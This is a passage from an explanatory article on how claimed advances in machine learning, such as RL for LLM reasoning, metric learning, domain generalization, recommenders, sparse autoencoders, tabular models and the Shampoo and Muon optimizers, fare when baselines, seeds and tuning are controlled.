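Those calculations do not account for luck in which questions were on the test, but the 2025 contest gives a rough check. DeepScaleR kept a lead of 8.0 points, while FastCuRL's fell to 4.7 and STILL-3's fell from 6.0 to 1.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods had overfitted older benchmarks. That is plausible, but 30 more questions are too few to establish it for any one model.

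Reinforcement learning helped more when the starting model had not already learned from R1's solutions. A method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, still below the 82.9% of Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Open Reasoner Zero beat the instruction-tuned version of its starting model on five of six benchmarks. Training models to imitate worked solutions from larger models produced bigger gains on the AIME. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on the 2024 contest, compared with 12.3% for its starting model.

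### Starting scores that were too low

An apparent gain can also come from testing the starting model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of the papers, the starting model's score was well below the score reported by its developers or measured in a standardized test. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Prabhu had also worked on the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

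One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, against about 29 points with correct rewards. The paper reported a starting score of about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Better testing might therefore account for 15 of the 21.4 points. But Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models. Those models might also have scored higher with better testing, so the comparison does not establish how large the gains were.

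*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the finding that random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same rewards had little effect on a Llama model or made it worse. The Qwen model's starting score dropped sharply when the researchers used the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Reinforcement learning mostly brought the score back to what the model had achieved before that training, without the template.

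Memorization may also play a part. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The review lists two other explanations: a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing tendencies, and the model's general strength. As of October 2026, the review considered the question open.

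Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about which gains are real in *Mirage or Method?*, because they tested models the same way before and after training. They used MATH-500 and SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. One version of the training rewarded only the answer's format, whether or not it was right.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic (%) |
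|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 0.8 |

On MATH-500, rewarding the format helped Qwen almost as much as random rewards did. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.6% for the same untrained model, so the 40.8% is probably too low as well. Only training with correct rewards clearly beats 64.6%. The puzzle results support ordinary reinforcement learning more strongly, because rewarding the format did not help there, while correct rewards added 41 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama.

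Wu and colleagues also found that random rewards raised Qwen's score on another group of puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%. The model showed no sign of having memorized these puzzles, so memorization cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that random rewards work mainly when a model is already capable of the task.

Other gains from ordinary reinforcement learning have held up over repeated tests. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each model ten times. Training raised an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 68.8% to 74.0% on MATH and from 88.4% to 91.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Random variation in the model's answers made these averages uncertain by only about 0.4 points either way.

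A software bug can weaken a baseline without anyone noticing. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined five methods that combine imitating worked solutions with reinforcement learning in a single stage. Each had appeared to beat the standard recipe of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. But a bug in DeepSpeed, a popular training program, had discarded part of the data in each update of the baseline. Fixing that bug closed most of the gap, and after further corrections the standard recipe beat all five methods on mathematical tasks like those used in training. The new methods might still add something to a sound baseline, but the published comparisons do not show this.

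### Training again with new seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models that other people had already trained, so each of their results comes from a single training run. Training with another seed might have produced a better or worse model. Researchers have known about this problem in reinforcement learning for years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated robot, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves were clearly different.

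Repeated training runs are still uncommon in research on language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) audited 42 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps of a long answer deserve the reward. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning reported repeated runs, compared with nine of the 27 on agents and related systems. One reason is cost, which limited *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) to running three seeds for just one of its comparisons. In that comparison, a gain of 1.8 points on the 2024 AIME held up across the seeds.

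*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO, a standard algorithm that has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained models of two sizes with three seeds each and averaged the scores over six mathematical benchmarks, with 32 answers per question. The new method scored higher for every combination of size and seed, by between 1.9 and 2.4 points. This gain is too consistent to attribute to the seed, although a 2-point gain would be undetectable in a single run of the AIME.

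The results in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) were less consistent. This paper also compares a new method with GRPO on AIME problems, using three seeds. In the main experiment, the new method solved 8.6% of problems on a single attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%. With the other two seeds, GRPO was slightly ahead. Over all three seeds, the new method averaged 8.4% and GRPO averaged 8.2%, so most of the one-point gain in the main experiment was luck. The new method had a clearer advantage when models got 256 attempts at each problem and needed only one success. It scored higher than GRPO with every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

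### How often one method beats another

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose a test that takes all this randomness into account. The researcher runs methods A and B in pairs, with a new random split of the data and new seeds for each pair, and counts how often A wins:

P(A > B) ≈ number of pairs that A wins / number of pairs

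The researcher then calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the pairs and recounting the wins. A's advantage is significant if the whole interval lies above 0.5, the value for two equally good methods. Bouthillier and colleagues also require the advantage to be large enough to matter, which means that the upper end of the interval must exceed a threshold they suggest setting at 0.75.

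Suppose A wins 16 of 20 pairs. The estimate is 0.80, with an interval from about 0.60 to 0.95, so A passes both tests. If A wins only 12 of 20, the estimate is 0.60 and the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.80, so the advantage could be chance. If A wins 120 of 200, the estimate is still 0.60, but the interval narrows to between 0.53 and 0.67. A is almost certainly better, but by too little to pass the second test.

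If both methods' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a 0.75 probability that one beats the other corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation. The averages and standard deviations in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues imply that DeepScaleR would beat its starting model in about 85% of single runs on the 2024 AIME, and Open-RS1 in about 51%. These figures reflect only random variation in the models' answers; the full test would also vary the training seeds and the questions. Three seeds are too few for the test, because a new method that was only as good as the old one would still win all three comparisons an eighth of the time.

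Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often different ways of comparing methods lead to the wrong conclusion. When they compared one run of each method, they found false improvements about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. When they compared averages of 50 runs, they found false improvements less than 5% of the time but missed about 90% of meaningful ones. With their own test, the two error rates were about 5% and 30%. They acknowledge that averaging missed so many improvements mainly because they required a lead of about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. A standard t-test, they note, would adjust this threshold to the amount of noise.

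They also measured where the variation came from in five tasks involving images, text and biology, changing one source at a time. Redrawing the data had the largest effect. New initial weights usually produced less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter search produced about as much as new weights did.

Ideally, a researcher would therefore tune each method again for every pair, but 100 such measurements took 1,070 hours of computing. Tuning once and then varying everything else took 21 hours and came reasonably close to this ideal on most tasks. Changing only the initial weights, which was then the usual practice, helped much less because the runs still shared the same data and tuning. Even on the task where it worked best, the average of 100 such runs was about as precise as the average of two fully independent runs.

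## Simple baselines that held up, and one that was overtaken

If unequal tuning and lucky runs produced much of a field's apparent progress, older and simpler methods should catch up when researchers test everything under the same conditions. In such comparisons across several fields, the older methods have often done surprisingly well. Few comparisons found the old and new methods fully equal, though, and for predictions from tables of data, newer methods eventually outperformed the older one that had long been preferred.

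### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same thing end up close together. Image search and face verification both use it. Much of the research concerns the loss, the formula that training tries to minimize. The contrastive loss, from 2006, takes two matching images at distance p and two non-matching images at distance q:

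loss = max(0, p − a) + max(0, b − q)

The contrastive loss, from 2006, penalizes matching images that are further apart than a distance a and non-matching images that are closer than a distance b. The triplet loss, also from 2006, compares an image with one match and one non-match, and requires only that the match be closer by some margin. Later papers proposed many losses that were more complicated, and often reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

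Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced much of this improvement to poor baselines. Most papers copied low scores for the two old losses, and some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 paper. Its code used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images, so a batch of 32 images would supply 16 of its 496 possible pairs. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1.

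Papers also started from different networks. Before any metric learning, the image closest to a given one in a dataset of bird photographs showed the same species 41.1% of the time with GoogleNet and 48.7% with ResNet50. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 but compared its results with those of methods that used GoogleNet. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the best test accuracy reached during training.

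Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network, image processing and batch size. An automatic search tried 50 configurations for each method, using only half of the categories in each dataset. The researchers then trained each method ten times with its best configuration and tested it on the other half. The table shows how often the image closest to a test image belonged to the same category.

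| Dataset | Before metric learning (%) | Contrastive loss (%) | Triplet loss (%) | Best later method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 46.9 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

Musgrave and colleagues call the progress since 2006 "marginal at best". That is fair for the birds dataset but a little harsh for cars and products. On cars, the best later method made about a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. The best methods on cars and products, CosFace and ArcFace, came from research on face verification, and metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons.

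Testing every method under the same conditions can also put some at a disadvantage. A loss called FastAP did poorly with batches of 32 images but caught up with the others on the bird dataset with batches of 256. An earlier comparison, *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019), had also found that recent methods perform very differently under shared conditions. According to Musgrave and colleagues, however, it mostly covered methods from 2017 or earlier and did not address tuning on the test set.

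A new loss that does no better than older ones on three datasets can still be useful elsewhere. One of the later losses, known as NT-Xent or InfoNCE, scored below the contrastive loss on birds and cars and only about a point above it on products. But OpenAI used a version of it in 2021 to train CLIP, an influential model that matches images with captions.

### Domain generalization

An image classifier may learn to recognize cows by the grass around them and fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Domain generalization tries to prevent such failures by training on several kinds of data, called domains, and testing on a kind the model has never seen. For example, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classify sketches.

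The plain approach, empirical risk minimization, minimizes the total error across all the training domains. More elaborate methods are designed to learn features that stay reliable across domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the network into a part φ that extracts features and a classifier w that uses them. It trains φ so that the same w is the best classifier in every training domain. Grass would fail this requirement if it indicated cows in one domain but not in another. Other methods make the features' distributions match across domains.

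Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with eight such alternatives on seven datasets. Every method used the same networks and image processing, and was tried with 20 random configurations for each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, the best alternative, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for the worst.

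Plain training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect the gains came from a larger network, stronger image processing and careful tuning, and say their result does not refute the earlier papers. The same changes might also improve the elaborate methods' published results, but in the direct comparison, where those methods had the same changes, they gained almost nothing over plain training on average.

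Choosing the settings is unusually hard in this field because a validation set should resemble the test data, but the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing among the 20 configurations. The effect of the selection method is clearest on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of tinted digits introduced with IRM, in which the relationship between image and label changes from one domain to another.

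| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) | Plain training, all seven datasets (%) | IRM, all seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

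IRM beats plain training by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST if the researcher chooses the settings with images from the test domain. The advantage disappears if the researcher uses held-out images from the training domains instead. IRM can therefore find a much better solution to this problem, but a user without data from the test domain has no way to recognize it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings. They argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it depends on an assumption about how the new domain resembles the old ones. The inventors should make that assumption, because the purpose of a method is to exploit such a resemblance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask researchers who use the test domain to choose settings to label those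 results clearly and limit how often they consult it. Their own limit was 20 times per method, once for each configuration.

Plain training has not done as well everywhere. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline organs and other structures in 3D medical scans, then tested them on scans from other hospitals, patient groups or types of scanner. On one set of scans, plain training scored 25.3 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outline, while GIN+IPA, a method that heavily distorts the training images, scored 50.3. On prostate scans from different hospitals, the gap was only 1.1 points (83.0 versus 84.1).

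This is a win for more varied training images rather than for invariance. When Diaz and colleagues trained a model only on features that barely change between types of scan, it did no better than a model that used the original images with heavy distortion. They give a mathematical reason. Let Y be the correct label, S the stable features and U the unstable ones, and let H(Y | S) measure how uncertain Y remains once S is known. Then, within any one domain:

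H(Y | S, U) < H(Y | S)

Throwing away U therefore loses information. The inequality follows almost directly from their assumption that U contains something useful that S lacks, so the mathematics mainly makes the loss from invariance explicit. Their method gives the network both kinds of features and hides some of them at random during training, so it cannot rely on the unstable ones alone. The method adds five lines of code to an ordinary training program.

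### Recommendation

Recommender systems predict which films, products or articles a person will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task. They could reproduce only seven of them with the original code and data.

They compared these seven with much simpler methods. One recommends the most popular items to everybody. Another recommends items similar to those the user already likes, where the similarity of items i and j is:

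s = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

Here rᵢ lists which users chose item i, so two items are similar if the same people chose both. The number h reduces the similarity of items that few people have chosen, since a small overlap could be a coincidence. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned each simple method by trying 35 settings on each dataset. They mostly kept the published settings for the neural methods, which was reasonable because the inventors had already tuned those settings for the same data.

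Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones, but the margins varied widely. In the table, the hit rate is how often a hidden item the user had chosen appears among the top ten recommendations, and recall is the share of such items that appear among the top fifty.

| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural method (%) | Best simpler method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Epinions, hit rate | 49.5 | 66.4 (most popular items) |
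| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall | 5.4 | 21.4 (items with similar descriptions) |
| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate | 87.2 | 87.4 (items chosen by the same people) |
| NeuMF | MovieLens, hit rate | 71.2 | 71.6 (a linear model) |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall | 41.4 | 40.0 (a linear model) |

NeuMF practically tied with the simpler methods, but other researchers had been using it as a strong baseline, so beating it proved little. Mult-VAE, the exception among the seven, was 10 to 20% better than the simplest methods, though it only tied with the linear model on one common measure of ranking quality.

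The SpectralCF method failed in a different way. Its creators published MovieLens data already split into training and test sets, and on that split it found 50% more of the hidden items than the best baseline. But popular items were far more common in the test set than they would be in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, the method did slightly worse on this measure than recommending the most popular items to everyone. They asked SpectralCF's creators about the split and received no explanation.

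An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) again found poorly tuned baselines, this time in papers on newer models that try to infer what a user wants. Some of these papers had also restricted the baselines by limiting how many numbers could represent each user or item.

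Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, tested four recommenders based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In every case, at least one existing method did as well or better. Some of the diffusion models' results also varied by up to 18% from run to run. A later version of the study covers nine models and reaches similar conclusions.

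Benigni and colleagues think the technique suits the task badly. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into varied, realistic examples, which is useful for making pictures. A standard recommendation test rewards one best list for each user, not variety. The recommenders they examined suppressed most of the randomness, so these models still needed the computation of a diffusion model but lost much of its benefit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Eval4DiRec*, they put 14 diffusion-based recommenders through standardized tests and see strong potential in them, but say they do not assume these models are better than other kinds.

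### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Methods for training reasoning models became complicated within about a year. DeepScaleR, which did well in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, trained in three stages with rising limits on answer length. FastCuRL used five stages, and the later ProRL-V2 used nine, along with a penalty on long answers that changed during training. Authors often justified such additions by saying simpler training was unstable.

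He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, tried leaving almost all of this out. They used the standard algorithm GRPO. Within each group of answers to the same problem, it gives answer i an advantage based on its reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets two of eight right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. GRPO also clips the update, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has changed by about 20%. JustRL's one addition was to raise the upper limit to 28%, a common adjustment that lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. JustRL trained both starting models in a single stage with the same fixed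 settings.

| Starting model | Average before training (%) | JustRL (%) | More elaborate method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 37.7 | 54.9 | 53.1 (ProRL-V2) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7 | 64.3 | 63.8 (QuestA) |

These are averages over nine mathematical benchmarks. The starting scores look sound, since the first model did about as well on the 2024 AIME as in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. But several of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, and He and colleagues trained each model once, so the small leads over the elaborate methods could be luck. Equal scores would still support their argument that the extra techniques may be unnecessary.

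He and colleagues also report that JustRL used half as much computing as the elaborate methods, but they assumed that half of the answers generated by ProRL-V2 and QuestA were wasted, because those methods discard problems that the model always or never solves. If none were wasted, ProRL-V2 would have used about as much computing as JustRL, and QuestA about 15% more. The estimate also counts every answer at its maximum length. JustRL's limit was about 16,000 tokens, but the DeepSeek model's answers during training soon settled at 4,000 to 5,000.

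Two common additions made JustRL worse. A penalty on very long answers lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from about 55% to 50%, and combining the penalty with a more lenient answer checker lowered it to 45%. In both cases the model's choice of tokens became much less varied, which suggests that it stopped exploring too early. These were the only two additions that He and colleagues tested, and they used one small model. They lacked the computing power to run the rival methods under controlled conditions. They also took their settings from common practice, so the simple recipe benefited from other people's tuning.

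*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested many of these techniques one at a time on models with 4 and 8 billion weights, then combined two of them with the loss from PPO, an older algorithm, and called the result Lite PPO. The first technique calculates the advantage by subtracting the group's mean, as GRPO does, but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which is less erratic than the group's. Under GRPO's formula, if seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 when half are right, so problems that are nearly always or nearly never solved can have too much influence. The second technique gives every token equal weight, whereas GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less.

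Liu and colleagues report that Lite PPO beat both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on average across six mathematical benchmarks. In their tests of individual techniques, however, the benefits depended on the model and the length limit. Weighting tokens equally helped models fresh from pretraining, but models that had already learned to follow instructions usually did better with GRPO's weighting. Raising the upper clipping limit helped the instruction-trained models but did little for the others or even harmed them. Ignoring answers that ran over the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but much less when it was 20,000.

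Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO to see which ones it needs. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. These are the averages over five English-language benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights (%) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights (%) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights (%) |
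|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Without clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Learning only from above-average answers | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Without clipping or comparison within the group | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

Clipping seems dispensable here, although the version without it is not clearly better. More than half of that version's lead on the smallest model comes from one extra correct answer on a 40-question benchmark. On two Chinese benchmarks, the Llama model averaged 26.6% without clipping and 30.1% with it. Clipping may not matter because it limits how far the model can move from the version that wrote the answers, and if training makes only one update per batch of answers, there is nothing to clip. Liu and colleagues found that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in models fresh from pretraining.

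The ablation also showed that the other two parts matter. Without below-average answers to learn from, the smallest model ended below its starting score of 19.8%. The larger Qwen model also fell below its starting score, 32.8%, when the comparison within each group was removed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing internally. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers x inside a language model at some point and rewrites it as a much longer list f, most of which is zero. It then reconstructs x from f. Training minimizes:

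‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second keeps most entries in f at zero. Researchers hoped that each entry would correspond to a concept people can understand, such as a language or a kind of error. If so, these features should help detect concepts inside a model or steer its behavior.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders at detection mainly with simple probes, such as a weighted sum of the original numbers in x, on 113 datasets. The tests included difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, where readable features ought to help. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that asking the model in a prompt worked best for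 steering, and that autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detection. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar disappointments and gave the technique lower priority.

Defenders replied that these tests used the autoencoders badly or for the wrong purpose. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pointed out that some features respond to a concept in the text while others influence what the model writes. Using only the second kind made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods that learn from labeled examples. This resembles the rule of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, because the autoencoder became useful only with a good way to choose among its features.

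*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) responds to the criticism by defending sparse autoencoders as a tool for discovery. A probe needs labeled examples of a concept, so it cannot find one that nobody has thought to look for. This seems to be the strongest remaining argument for the technique. The 2025 comparisons give good reason to prefer probes and prompts when the concept is already known, but they mostly did not test discovery.

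### Boosted trees and tables of data

Neural networks took over image recognition and language processing long before they did well on ordinary tables, such as a bank's records with one row per customer. The usual choice for tables was gradient-boosted decision trees. This method adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x)

Here hₘ is the newest tree and the learning rate η controls how much it contributes. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared trees with neural networks on 45 datasets. They tuned both extensively, and trees still performed better on tables of around 10,000 rows.

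TabPFN changed this by moving nearly all of the work to before the user arrives. Its developers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on millions of artificial tables that they generated with random rules. Given a new table, it reads the labeled rows together with the rows to predict, and fills in the missing labels without any further training. In effect, it approximates this calculation:

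p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

D is the user's labeled data, and t is a rule that might have produced it. The formula averages the predictions of all the possible rules, giving more weight to those that fit the data. Computing this average exactly would be infeasible, so the network learns to approximate it from its artificial examples.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that the second version of TabPFN beat all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. But TabArena (2025), an independent benchmark, found that tree-based methods were still competitive, that neural networks caught up when they had plenty of time and several models were combined, and that pretrained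 models such as TabPFN did best on small tables.

TabPFN-2.5 followed in November 2025 and handled tables of up to 50,000 rows. Its developers, who sell products based on it, reported that it clearly beat tuned trees on TabArena. With default settings on both sides, it also beat XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and on 87% of larger ones. Untuned XGBoost is a weak baseline, so the comparison with tuned trees is more informative. The lead author, Léo Grinsztajn, had also led the 2022 study in which trees won.

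Trees remain a sensible choice for very large tables, or where predictions have to be made quickly and with little computation. The 2022 result fairly compared the methods that existed then, but it could not show that neural networks would never catch up. TabPFN is also hard to classify as simple or elaborate. It took far more computing and mathematics to create than a set of boosted trees, but its user has much less to tune.

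### Which re-evaluations get published

We cannot estimate from these cases what share of elaborate methods fail. A study showing that a whole field overstated its progress is surprising and easy to publish, while one that confirms an earlier result may look like wasted effort. Suppose 30 of 100 elaborate methods are no better than a simple baseline. If researchers publish 90% of the re-evaluations that find a failure and 30% of those that confirm a success, readers will see 27 failures and 21 successes, an apparent failure rate of 56% instead of 30%.

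Researchers also choose what to re-evaluate. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) surveys the 51 papers accepted by the reproducibility track of RecSys, the field's main conference, from 2020 to 2025. Seventeen each reproduced a single earlier paper, which in twelve cases was at most three years old. Said and Bellogín suggest that researchers pick work that is influential and still under discussion. Fashionable methods may be more likely to have inflated results than methods in use for a decade. The track's 2026 rules also ask for new scientific insight beyond rerunning the experiments, which could make a plain confirmation harder to publish.

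The recommendation studies are not fully independent either, since Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach worked on both 2019 studies and the 2025 study of diffusion models. Benigni and colleagues do report contrary evidence from an earlier comparison, in which some complex graph-based recommenders beat traditional methods on some datasets, although the best of them was often one of the simplest. Wen and colleagues also confirmed part of the gains claimed for new optimizers.

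A researcher can avoid part of the problem by deciding which papers to test before seeing any results. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did this in their first study by including every relevant paper from four conferences, but they could not reproduce 11 of the 18 papers and so could not test them. The failure rate among the 18 could therefore be anywhere from 33%, if simple methods would have beaten none of those 11, to 94%, if they would have beaten all of them.

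## Elaborate mathematics that improved results

Simple baselines have often survived retesting, but so have some methods that took difficult mathematics to find. The best evidence comes from optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. These kept part of their lead over AdamW even after Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned it properly. Other mathematical work has reduced the tuning that networks need, or led to new architectures that later became much simpler.

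### Shampoo and the theory of regret

Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer published in 2018, came out of online convex optimization, a theory about making repeated decisions without knowing what comes next. In each round t, a learner picks weights Wₜ, then sees a convex loss function fₜ and pays fₜ(Wₜ). The learner's regret after T rounds is the total paid, minus the total for the best fixed choice in hindsight:

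regret = Σ fₜ(Wₜ) − min over W of Σ fₜ(W)

If regret grows no faster than √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an opponent chooses the losses.

AdaGrad, an earlier method from this theory, achieves such a guarantee by recording how the gradients of different weights have varied together. It multiplies each new gradient by the inverse square root of this record. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the full record has a trillion entries. The practical version of AdaGrad keeps only one entry per weight, an approach later used in Adam.

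Shampoo replaces the full record with two much smaller ones. If G is the layer's gradient, written as a matrix, the update is:

L ← L + GGᵀ, R ← R + GᵀG, W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

L tracks how the rows of the gradient vary together, and R does the same for the columns. In the example, each has only a million entries. The fourth roots come from the proof, which shows that a combination of the square roots of L and R can replace AdaGrad's full record. Taking the inverse square root of that combination leaves an inverse fourth root on each side of the gradient. Recent versions reduce the weight of old gradients over time instead of adding them up forever, as Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*.

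Shampoo's guarantee, like Adam's theorem, covers only convex problems and so does not apply to neural networks. Unlike Adam's, Shampoo's update rule was derived from its proof.

### Muon step by step

Keller Jordan and others released Muon in late 2024. It does without L and R. For each weight matrix, one update goes as follows:

1. Add the new gradient to a fading total of earlier ones, as in ordinary momentum: M ← βM + G.
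2. Split M into its singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. Each column of V is a pattern of inputs, the matching column of U is a pattern of outputs, and the matching singular value in Σ measures how strongly M links the two.
3. Replace every singular value with 1, which leaves O = UVᵀ.
4. Take the step W ← W − ηO.

Suppose M has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It is the sum of a matrix with 4.5 in every position, which has a singular value of 9, and a matrix with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which has a singular value of 1. Muon divides the first matrix by 9 and leaves the second unchanged, so their sum becomes the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adam's first step would divide each entry of M by its absolute value, which gives a matrix of ones. That matrix has singular values of 2 and 0, so Adam would move only in the direction of the first matrix.

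Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow. Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications alone, using a procedure called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and calls the result X. It then repeats:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The matrix (XXᵀ)X has the same patterns of inputs and outputs as X, but with each singular value cubed. Every repetition therefore turns each singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵, without calculating σ itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives its choice of coefficients in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its language models of that name. For eight repetitions it uses 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which raise small singular values quickly, and for two more it uses 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which settle them at 1. In the example, this gives:

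| Stage | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial division | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| After 1 repetition | 0.706 | 0.374 |
| After 2 repetitions | 1.108 | 1.053 |
| After 8 repetitions | 1.094 | 1.134 |
| After 10 repetitions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

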